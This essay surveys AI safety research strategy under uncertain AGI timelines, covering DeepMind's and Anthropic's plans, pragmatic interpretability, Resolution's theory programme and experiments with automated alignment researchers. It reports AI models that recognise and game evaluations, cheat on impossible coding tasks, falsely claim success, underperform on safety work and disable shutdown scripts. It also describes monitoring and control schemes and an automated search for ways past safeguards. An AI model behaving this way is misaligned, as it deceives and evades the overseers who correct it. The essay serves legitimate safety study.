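
### Dividing the work between dates

Logarithmic returns also imply that a whole field should usually spread its effort. Suppose the field has *R* units of effort to use now and spends *a* of them on early arrival. The rest goes to late arrival, for which people will do another *F* units of work in later years. If relevance is the same throughout, the best division satisfies

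$$\frac{a}{F + R - a} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)}$$

Suppose a field has 100 units of effort to spend now, and there is a 20% chance of early arrival. If nobody will do any more work later, the field should spend 20 units on early arrival, in line with the probability. If people will do another 300 units of work later, it should spend 80. If they will do another 900, the formula gives 200, which is more than the field has, so it should spend all 100 units on early arrival. A 20% chance is enough to justify this because later workers can work on the late-arrival problem.

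This works only if later workers can take over. They can build a monitor for the AI systems of 2035 as well as anyone could today, and probably better, but if they start a fifteen-year theory project in 2036, it won't be ready before 2051. A movement that starts late also misses the early years of compounding growth. Forethought warns that delaying some work for later dates has drawbacks, although it adds that research aimed at early arrival trains people who can move to other problems if AGI comes later. Of the work aimed at late arrival, the projects with the longest lead times therefore most need to start now.

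Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival instead of one strategy for both. Ord now recommends something similar. In July 2026 he told Rob Wiblin (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026) that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. He compared the problem to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take much longer.

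Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible arrival period, with individuals specialising according to their opportunities. Someone who can achieve something now should continue, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't abandon it just because AI might arrive first. The danger is that everyone prepares for the same period. He thinks governments still give too little weight to early arrival, while some of his own colleagues are overconfident that AI will arrive early.

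Ord estimates that the risk of finishing too late might reduce the expected value of a project that needs five years by a fifth, or even half. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still clearly better after that reduction, and would remain better until the chance of being too late reached 90%. But a project that would do only twice as much good stops being worthwhile at 50%, and people with short timelines may already think the chance is higher than that.

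By the same calculation, the theory team's fifteen-year project loses much more of its expected value. At a yearly arrival chance of 10%, it loses 78%, so the finished theory would need to be about four and a half times as valuable as immediately useful work to have the same expected value. At 20%, it would need to be twenty times as valuable.

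## Safety research meant to be useful at any date

A company that might build AGI within five years needs a safety plan that doesn't rely on a theory that would take fifteen to develop. Google DeepMind's plan is what Shah and colleagues call an "anytime" approach, a set of protections that the company could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. In computer science, an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it and a better one the longer it runs.

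### Google DeepMind's anytime approach

Shah and colleagues base the plan on what they call the "uncertain timelines assumption", which they support by showing how much forecasts have disagreed. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine of roughly human intelligence in 1993, give or take ten years. The researcher Tom Davidson later used a model based on computing and economic growth to estimate a median date of 2043 for AI as important as the industrial revolution. His second method, based only on comparable developments and not on how AI works, gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

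Forecasts have also changed quickly. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When researchers were surveyed a year later, the date was 2047. A review of 95 older predictions found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour quick research, but Shah and colleagues think that a company building the most advanced AI must have safety methods it can use if the early forecasts are right. Outside the main plan, they recommend longer-term research on agent foundations (the basic theory of goal-directed systems), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

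The main plan consists mostly of work that engineers can add to companies' existing methods of building AI. The first line of defence is to train a model that has the intended goals. This requires people to judge answers they may not fully understand, so two copies of the model might compete to find flaws in each other's answers while a person decides which is right. Researchers also search for situations where the model behaves badly and train it on those.

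The second line of defence is designed for the case where the training has failed. The company treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

The plan also postpones work on some dangers, including goal drift and those specific to superintelligence. In goal drift, a model reasons its way to new concepts after training and its goals change as a result. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues thought models were too weak at this kind of learning for goal drift to be urgent, and proposed to watch for improvement and deal with the risk when there was more evidence. This policy works only if the warning comes early enough for researchers to develop a response, which it might not if the response depended on a new theory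 of goals.

"Anytime" is also partly an aspiration. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The easiest safety case for the models of early 2025 was that they could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues warned that this might soon stop being true. The researchers were far from able to certify a model as safe by understanding how it works. If AGI had arrived in the summer of 2025, their company would have had to rely heavily on monitoring and restrictions that still had open research problems.

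The plan also assumes that companies will keep building AI roughly as they do now. If a different method took over, many of the protections would no longer be appropriate. A general theory of goals might still apply, and comparing only completion dates overlooks this one advantage of foundational research.

### Plans with a date attached

Three months before DeepMind's paper, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had asked for a more specific plan. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any safety plan he gave it that caused no more than three months' delay. He wanted to have a good answer and thought nobody had published one.

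Hobbhahn's own sketch had two minimum requirements. The company had to keep its most advanced model from being stolen or copying itself elsewhere, and it had to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not successfully scheming, that is, getting away with pursuing hidden goals while pretending to cooperate. He assumed that researchers would have no major scientific breakthroughs, only better versions of their existing tools.

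He put the most urgent work in a first layer. He argued that developers should keep building models that reason in words people can read, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes ones five times as expensive. Monitors would read that reasoning. If it stopped being readable, the main defence would be control, meaning methods for limiting the harm a model can do even if it is scheming. The first layer also included better tests, stronger security and research into why models scheme.

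Hobbhahn put fundamental research in the second layer. He wanted it to continue, but with two or three years left he considered "figuring out the fundamentals first" too risky. His view is close to the conclusion of the argument about timescale pressure, although he still thought partial results could serve as supporting evidence in a larger plan.

One commenter thought Hobbhahn had overstated how much was indispensable. The commenter argued that if the first AI to speed up alignment research reasoned legibly and people monitored it, that alone would very likely prevent successful scheming. Hobbhahn largely accepted this and restated his claim in terms of how much risk people should tolerate. Leaving out part of the first layer would exceed that level, he said, but would not make catastrophe certain. His fallback has since become more important because OpenAI now finds that it can rely less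 and less on reading its models' reasoning.

Some practical work also has a long lead time. Hobbhahn doubted that companies could meet the highest security standard within two or three years. He noted that some measures needed years of development, so a company would have to start on them before they seemed necessary. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 when it considered moving important work onto isolated networks. In May it doubted this would be feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built prototypes and expected to start using some isolated systems soon.

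That project is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of the more detailed public plans of 2026. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that grades AI companies, had found no explicit Anthropic strategy for controlling or aligning AGI. The roadmap gives target dates for several goals:

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
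|---|---|---|
| Attack Anthropic's own safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Investigate misuse with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development and use AI to check the records | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |
| Uphold the constitution that describes how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired |

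Anthropic completed the first goal with an automated system that searched for ways past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The company compared the system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Practical safety work can evidently go very fast when success is easy to measure.

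Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for security improvements is July 2027, so the improvements could come months after the capability that makes them most necessary.

Anthropic's archive of past goals lists the alignment goal with a target of 1 October. The company has not replaced it with another dated goal and is now considering which alignment goals would be most effective. It says it achieved much of the original goal. It kept the constitution public, tested models against it and made interpretability part of its assessments, but it tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended. It dropped one routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

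A company may have good reason not to set a target for alignment, since a bad target can be worse than none. But it can set a date for finishing a monitoring system because it knows what a finished one looks like. Setting a date for alignment is much harder because there is no generally accepted test of whether a model's goals are good. A plan made of measurable targets can therefore end up focused on security and monitoring, even if its makers consider alignment more important.

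Public plans may also fail to bind the companies that publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

### Interpretability at DeepMind

Time pressure can change the research within a single field as well as a company's priorities. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Training sets the billions of numbers in a network, and no programmer writes down what they mean. DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, recovering the algorithms they had learned.

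In December 2025 the team announced that it had changed course over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) recommends starting from a goal that would help AGI go well, then finding a proxy task on which researchers can measure progress today. For example, if the goal is to discover hidden goals in future AI systems, the proxy task might be for one group to train a hidden goal into a present-day model and for another group to try to find it without being told what it is.

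Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model. Projects driven by curiosity are still welcome, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is leading anywhere. Eventually the researchers should test their insight on a proxy task, and if they can't find a suitable one, they should usually move on.

The team had learned this partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to rebuild *x* from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept that people can understand. In a standard version, training minimises

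$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $f_i$ is the strength of feature *i*. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The team found designs that achieved smaller errors with the same number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it seemed unrealistic, and the researchers couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what a given improvement would let them do.

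The team learned much more about sparse autoencoders once it tried them on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few of their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The method also did poorly at making models forget information. It was better at turning up things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team thought sparse autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, so it reduced its work on them.

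Its preferred example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Nanda also opened his talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

A simple calculation explains why a perfect score can mean so little. Suppose that a model would misbehave in a share *m* of the test scenarios if it thought they were real. It recognises a share *a* of them as tests, whichever scenarios they are, and always behaves well when it does. The testers then observe a rate of

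$$r = m(1-a)$$

If the model recognises every test, *r* is zero whatever the value of *m*.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal state on a pair of prompts chosen to isolate the idea of being tested. They then subtracted the difference from its internal state while it worked, a technique called steering. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, so the true rate, *m*, could be higher. If the model still recognised half of the tests, for example, *m* would be 16%. The true rate could also be lower, because the subtraction itself might have made the model behave worse. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

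Lindsey's team needed far less than a complete understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts, despite years of work by many people.

Nanda's team used an even simpler method, reading the model's written reasoning, to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. They concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown did, it always complied. That explanation may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

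### How much timelines had to do with it

Short timelines alone don't explain this move away from foundational research, though they did influence it. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values work that would be useful within two to five years, because it takes seriously the chance that AGI will arrive by then. Nanda and colleagues add that today's models are better stand-ins for dangerous ones if those arrive soon.

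But they say timelines are only part of the reason. They would want frequent feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because they think long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps and researchers without clear milestones easily fool themselves.

They were also disappointed by their own and other people's results from complete reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks can compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Newer models reason at length and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain. Those models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as awareness of being tested, which had been almost entirely theoretical before 2025.

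Nearly all of these reasons would have remained even if the team had learned that AGI was thirty years away, and a ten-year horizon would probably not have made the team abandon reverse-engineering if it had been going well. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, likewise says the most ambitious vision is probably dead because of technical and practical barriers.

Timelines probably mattered most to how much longer the team was willing to pursue complete reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment, and they think some people should continue with it. A team that expected to have thirty years could more easily keep working on it to find out.

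### Curiosity and deadlines

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to choosing projects this way in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thought that planning around impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years would steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin considering only plans that would work within a decade. They could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them.

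He complained more broadly that much of the AI safety field no longer tried to solve alignment. He had in mind dangerous-capability tests, forecasting scenarios and frightening demonstrations, which he thought served mainly to persuade politicians and company leaders. He considered Nanda's programme more principled but worried that it could shift towards persuasion too. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently when tested might help engineers fix the models, or it might only produce better evidence for a policy debate.

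Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's 2025 paper, replied that many people disagree with Ngo about what reduces risk. In his view, the "vast, vast majority" of progress in the world is incremental, so people who think they can succeed through incremental work should generally prefer it. He gave monitoring a model's reasoning, AI control and better human oversight as examples of work that could make the difference between catastrophe and survival. People might not be able to tell beforehand that it would.

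This last concession matters to Ngo, who wants people to know that a method will work before they depend on it. He doesn't think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. Engineering might reduce the risk, but he thinks this would take some luck, and that such work can also do harm. He regarded agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as almost the only robustly good areas of AI safety. Shah agreed that incremental work could backfire, but thought that overall it reduced the risk substantially.

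Shah's claim about progress in general doesn't show what alignment needs. Engineers built useful steam engines more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained the theory of heat engines, but nobody could have built a nuclear reactor by tinkering, without knowing nuclear physics. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers can keep improving their safeguards on each new model while they wait for the theory. But if alignment depends on theory as the reactor did, decades of such improvements may still leave out something essential.

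Ngo's examples have the opposite weakness. Newton's and Darwin's great books each took about twenty years, so a ten-year limit might well have prevented them, but removing the limit would not have produced them in five years. His argument is therefore a good reason to protect some curiosity-driven research, but a much weaker reason to expect that research to be ready in time.

Anthropic's success with evaluation awareness supports both sides. Nanda and colleagues use it to illustrate proxy tasks, but they report that it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful before then. Several steering methods stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't reveal any blackmail, so the researchers might have stopped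 too early if that silence had been their target.

So curiosity helped, as Ngo would expect, but it was curiosity about the latest model, guided by quick experiments, and it did not require a decade of theory. Nanda and colleagues also credit Lindsey's team with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a sharper version of the objection, about how researchers score methods. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that treat it as a closed box, but still have to outperform them. Researchers then keep whatever work improved the score, even if it didn't produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by spotting explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. They also allow proxy tasks that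 measure understanding directly, such as predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether safety methods keep working as models improve by fixing the details of a method on one generation of models, then applying it unchanged to the next two or three. If steering continued to expose behaviour that models hide during tests, Shah's confidence in incremental progress would look well founded. If methods stopped working with each new generation and researchers had to start again, the case for a deeper theory would be stronger.

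Researchers should also test deeper theories. They could use a theory to predict, before anyone runs the experiment, how a new model will behave in conditions where simpler methods give the wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complicated method from reverse-engineering or mathematical theory if it verifiably worked on an important task. Several such successes would be good evidence that they had given up too early.

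The hidden-goal exercise could be used to compare two teams with equal time and money, one relying on a model's internal workings and the other on its behaviour alone. It would need to be harder than the original version, in which investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to plant the goal. A clever text search could find those documents without much understanding of the model.

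None of these tests can fully reproduce an AI system that can take over and is trying to avoid detection, so success on today's models would only partly address Ngo's worry about luck. A few years without a practical result also wouldn't refute a theory that was expected to take fifteen, unless its supporters had named earlier milestones.

The incremental methods can at least produce this evidence soon, because companies release new models several times a year. Evidence for a slow-developing theory may take as long to arrive as the theory itself. A researcher who could do either kind of work equally well, and who thinks AGI is likely before 2030, therefore has a good reason to choose incremental work. But the few people already making progress on a deep theory might be mediocre at building monitors, so this is a poor reason to redirect them.

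## Leaving unfinished research for AI systems to complete

People who are good at deep theory might not have to finish it themselves. Premise 3, that unfinished foundations help little, assumes that the work stops when the people doing it run out of time. Vladimir Nesov challenged this in 2025 in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems may become able to do research, and could then continue work that people would have needed decades to finish.
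2. How well people can direct those systems, and choose what to direct them towards, depends on how well people already understand the subject.
3. An incomplete theory adds to that understanding even if it is nowhere near practical use.
4. Partial progress is therefore worth making in the last years, or even months, before AI takes over research.

Without such a theory, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov was thinking mainly of agent foundations and decision theory (the study of rational choice), since AI control and interpretability are more likely to be useful soon anyway. His argument holds even if AGI is certain to arrive early, whereas most arguments for slow projects depend on there being some chance that it arrives late.

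The second step matters most, because a head start saves AI systems little time. Suppose the theory team has finished three years of a fifteen-year project when AI systems take over and work ten times as fast. The team's work saves the AI systems less than four months. If they work a hundred times as fast, it saves them eleven days. Early human work is valuable mainly if it helps people choose the right problem and recognise a right answer.

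One reader of Nesov's post concluded that theorists should concentrate on making a handover possible by finding a way to verify results and some evidence about whether the approach can work at all. Another advised leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. A theory team that followed this advice would start with the hardest conceptual problems and leave the routine proofs for later.

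### How much an unfinished theory is worth

A third reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but thought that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. This reader doubted that deep theory was the best use of time that could go to monitoring present systems or to policy.

The reader did not explain the figure of ten, but the two imaginary teams can illustrate what it would mean. Let *v* be the share of a finished theory's value that an unfinished one keeps if AGI arrives first. With a yearly chance *h* of arrival, the theory team scores

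$$V_{\text{theory}} = e^{-15h} + v\,(1 - e^{-15h})$$

| Yearly chance of arrival | Theory, no partial value | Theory, *v* = 0.1 | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Even if an unfinished theory keeps only a tenth of its full value, the theory team comes out ahead at a yearly chance of 10%, where it was previously behind. The two options now tie at 12.8% instead of 9.3%. At 20%, the monitor is still the better choice, and an unfinished theory would have to keep about 16% of its full value to match it.

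This formula favors theory because it assigns the same value to one year's progress as to fourteen years'. *v* is also easy to overestimate, since it should include only what the head start adds. If an AI would have found the same theory without help, the unfinished human version added nothing.

The same reader worried that the head start could even do harm, because agent foundations might be misguided and handing it to AI systems would then entrench its mistakes. The reader preferred to give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. The reader also suspected that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it lets them continue their existing work. That may well be true of some theorists, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

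### Who would pay for the computing

AI systems can continue a theory only if somebody runs them on it. One reader replied to Nesov that the leaders of AI companies may not respect a line of research enough to assign their AI workforce to it, so theorists should build their own credibility now. Another reader thought company leaders would hardly matter, because several companies sell access to nearly their best models and outside researchers can use those.

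Others expected this access to shrink. A company might reserve most of its computing power for AI that speeds up the company's own research, or withhold a model that would be too useful in cyberwarfare. If progress is also accelerating, a public model only 90 days behind the best one could be far less capable.

By 2026, Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, had reported in its launch announcement that some of the most advanced models would not be widely available for significant periods. It expected that outside groups might need good security to get access to them. It also planned to spend heavily on computing, which could give theorists a place to work outside the AI companies.

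### Resolution's bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving co-founded Resolution in 2026 with colleagues from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group whose alignment research uses a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its first funder, Coefficient Giving, has promised it $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

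Explaining the plan to 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Irving said that AI models are best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs. Theory might therefore be easier to automate than experimental research, although AI companies do hardly any theory. According to Reed, models could take over proposing conjectures, searching for counterexamples, running numerical experiments and verifying proofs.

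Resolution's researchers want to prove that, under simplifying assumptions about training, a given method would make unsafe behaviour rare with enough data and training time. They don't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe, but they would then use experiments to learn how far the result holds when the assumptions are only roughly true.

This approach is a bet that some of the missing theory can be found quickly. Irving thinks the outlook is poor if alignment requires decades of very deep mathematics. But he hopes it might take only six months or a year to find a good way to model a fast reasoner that relies on rules of thumb, mainly because so few people have tried. Researchers have been studying "personas", the bundles of related traits that a model learns from human writing, for only a year or two.

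Resolution is also funding the slower kind of research that Nesov had in mind. Jeremy Gillen explains in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he and four colleagues will continue MIRI's style of agent foundations there and try to create new theory for understanding minds. Their progress will be one of the better tests of Nesov's argument, since they will have both an unfinished theory and plenty of AI labour.

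Irving also values negative results, which can be useful long before a theory is complete. His best example concerns debate, a training game that honest answers are supposed to win. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate, because the honest debater could insist only that something was wrong. AI debaters might also win this way, and Irving knows of no good solution.

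Companies can use a result like this to avoid a training method that would fail, or researchers can use it to learn what a better method has to overcome. It is a clear exception to premise 3, because knowing how debate can go wrong is useful even without a full theory of debate. It is weaker evidence for the value of theory in particular, since Barnes found the problem by experiment and the mathematical description came later.

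### Proving conjectures and choosing definitions

AI has already sped up some theoretical work that had been very slow. In 2026 it disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A proof made with AI followed in November for the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came through Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians historically settled about 6% of notable conjectures within ten years, but that record is no longer a good guide to how long such problems will stay open.

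In these successes, someone had already stated the problem exactly, and anyone with the right software can check a formal proof. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and waste only computing time on the failures. Alignment mostly lacks both exactly stated problems and solutions that software can check.

Alignment researchers don't yet have an exact statement for an AI to prove. Suppose a theorist defines a system's goal as whatever its behaviour maximises. Any behaviour maximises something, so a rock would have the goal of staying where it is. An AI could prove hundreds of theorems from this definition, and the proof checker Lean would accept them all, but none would help detect a dangerous goal.

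Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse at it than the best human researchers. They therefore expect to start with people and models gradually building up a body of work together. For the Erdős result, by contrast, OpenAI could leave its system to work alone on a long list of well-defined problems.

If humans still have to work out the definitions, that limits how much AI can speed up the research. Suppose the theory team would spend nine of its fifteen years on proofs and six on finding the right definitions. Even if AI completes the proofs instantly, the theory still takes six years, which is too long if AGI arrives in five.

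But the two kinds of work help each other. A theorist who can see the consequences of a definition in an afternoon will discard bad ones much sooner than one who needs months. Irving expects people to spend their time trying out definitions while models work out the mathematics. That could shorten the six years considerably, but we can't estimate by how much from the famous proofs, because they started from definitions that mathematicians had settled long before.

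### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Two experiments by researchers at Anthropic in 2026 tested automated safety research more directly. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small version of a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

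$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

A score of 0 means the strong student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

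The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on computer code. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that the judgements they had obtained from the underlying model were not good enough, so a better attempt might have succeeded.

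*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

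The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). All ten also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers submitted ideas for. The comparison favored the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But the agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and an AI that can cheaply test 150 ideas is useful even if its average idea is worse.

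In a test closer to real use, the August team had Claude Sonnet 5 work for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated test of behaviour, while the released model, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is much more encouraging than April's failure with a production model. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was working to improve scores on that kind of test, whereas Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes.

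### Whether human guidance helped

The same experiments offer some evidence on Nesov's second step, that AI systems do better if people already understand the subject. In April, agents that each began with a different, deliberately vague direction improved faster and finished higher than agents without one. In August, agents that began with a specific human idea did no better across 30 runs than agents that chose their own ideas across another 30.

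Human research may still have contributed to that second result, because both groups began with a survey of the published literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. This was a single run, so the difference could be chance. Still, the results fit a modest version of Nesov's claim, in which a body of earlier work helps but one expert's latest suggestion adds little.

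The agents' results also support the worry that unfinished research could pass on its mistakes. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed one approach from the existing literature, but on two other failures the agents abandoned their first approach when a different one scored better. They could tell from the scores when an inherited idea was holding them back. Nobody has a comparable score for agent foundations, so AI systems that inherit a mistaken theory of goals could keep building on it for a long time.

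### Errors that reviewers miss

Another reply to Nesov argued that the AI that would continue the research is itself misaligned and should not be trusted. Irving and three former colleagues think automated research could go badly wrong even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which even experts may disagree. Fixing a benchmark score is a crisp task, but deciding what the score implies about a much more capable model is fuzzy, and people may be consistently wrong about it.

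Developers often train models on human approval, which teaches them to avoid errors that people notice. The remaining errors are disproportionately ones that people miss, and they may also be unlike human errors. For example, an AI agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model under test could read it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

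Even correct studies can mislead when combined. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would miss a scheming model half the time and would always pass an honest one. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all would miss the scheming if that assumption were false. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, almost a hundred times higher. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

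There are already reasons for caution about leaving research to AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues collected figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Agents also cheated in both of Anthropic's experiments. In April, some changed their answer to one question at a time and watched the score to find the right answer. In August, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In November, OpenAI found that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research, a result Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

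Researchers have some ways to compensate. *Alignment is not solved* suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting ones several times. Repetition will catch a lucky result, but not a false assumption that every repetition shares. The paper adds that people could do far more research once AI does all the engineering, even if they must still supply the judgement. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes asking an agent during its work whether it would behave differently without a competition to win. This worked surprisingly well, although an agent could lie.

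Formal theory has an advantage here because people can accept a proof that Lean has checked even from an AI they don't trust, so long as they understand what the theorem says and why it matters. A dishonest AI could still mislead them by proving a true theorem about the wrong thing. Human theorists can guard against this if they have already worked out what a useful definition of a goal must capture, which may be the best reason to keep working on a theory they won't finish.

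### If safety and capability research both speed up

Automated research will not bring a theory in on time if it brings AGI forward just as much. Let the safety work take $L_s$ years at today's pace and AGI take $L_c$. If AI multiplies the speed of the two kinds of research by $s_s$ and $s_c$, the safety work finishes first only if

$$\frac{L_s}{s_s} < \frac{L_c}{s_c} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s_s}{s_c} > \frac{L_s}{L_c}$$

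Suppose AGI is five years away at the present pace.

| Speed of all research | AGI | Monitor | Theory | Theory is late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 5 years | 2 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 years | 1 year | 7.5 years | 5 years |
| Ten times as fast | 6 months | 2.4 months | 18 months | 1 year |

The order of completion never changes. Work on the theory must speed up more than three times as much as capability research to finish before AGI. The monitor would still be ready before AGI even if capability research sped up more than twice as much as work on the monitor.

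If AI systems speed up research, they shorten the delay between the arrival of AGI and a finished safety theory. A theory that is one year late could still be useful if people can change course a year after AGI arrives, while one that is ten years late probably could not. However, the same acceleration may also shorten the time people have to change course.

AI may also become capable of theoretical research only shortly before it becomes dangerous. If twelve years of human work remain and people can safely use such AI for only one year, it must work at least twelve times as fast as the human team. Resolution's founders say that automated alignment research must be possible if AGI is, though perhaps not before the AI systems become misaligned, and they are not confident that it will work in time.

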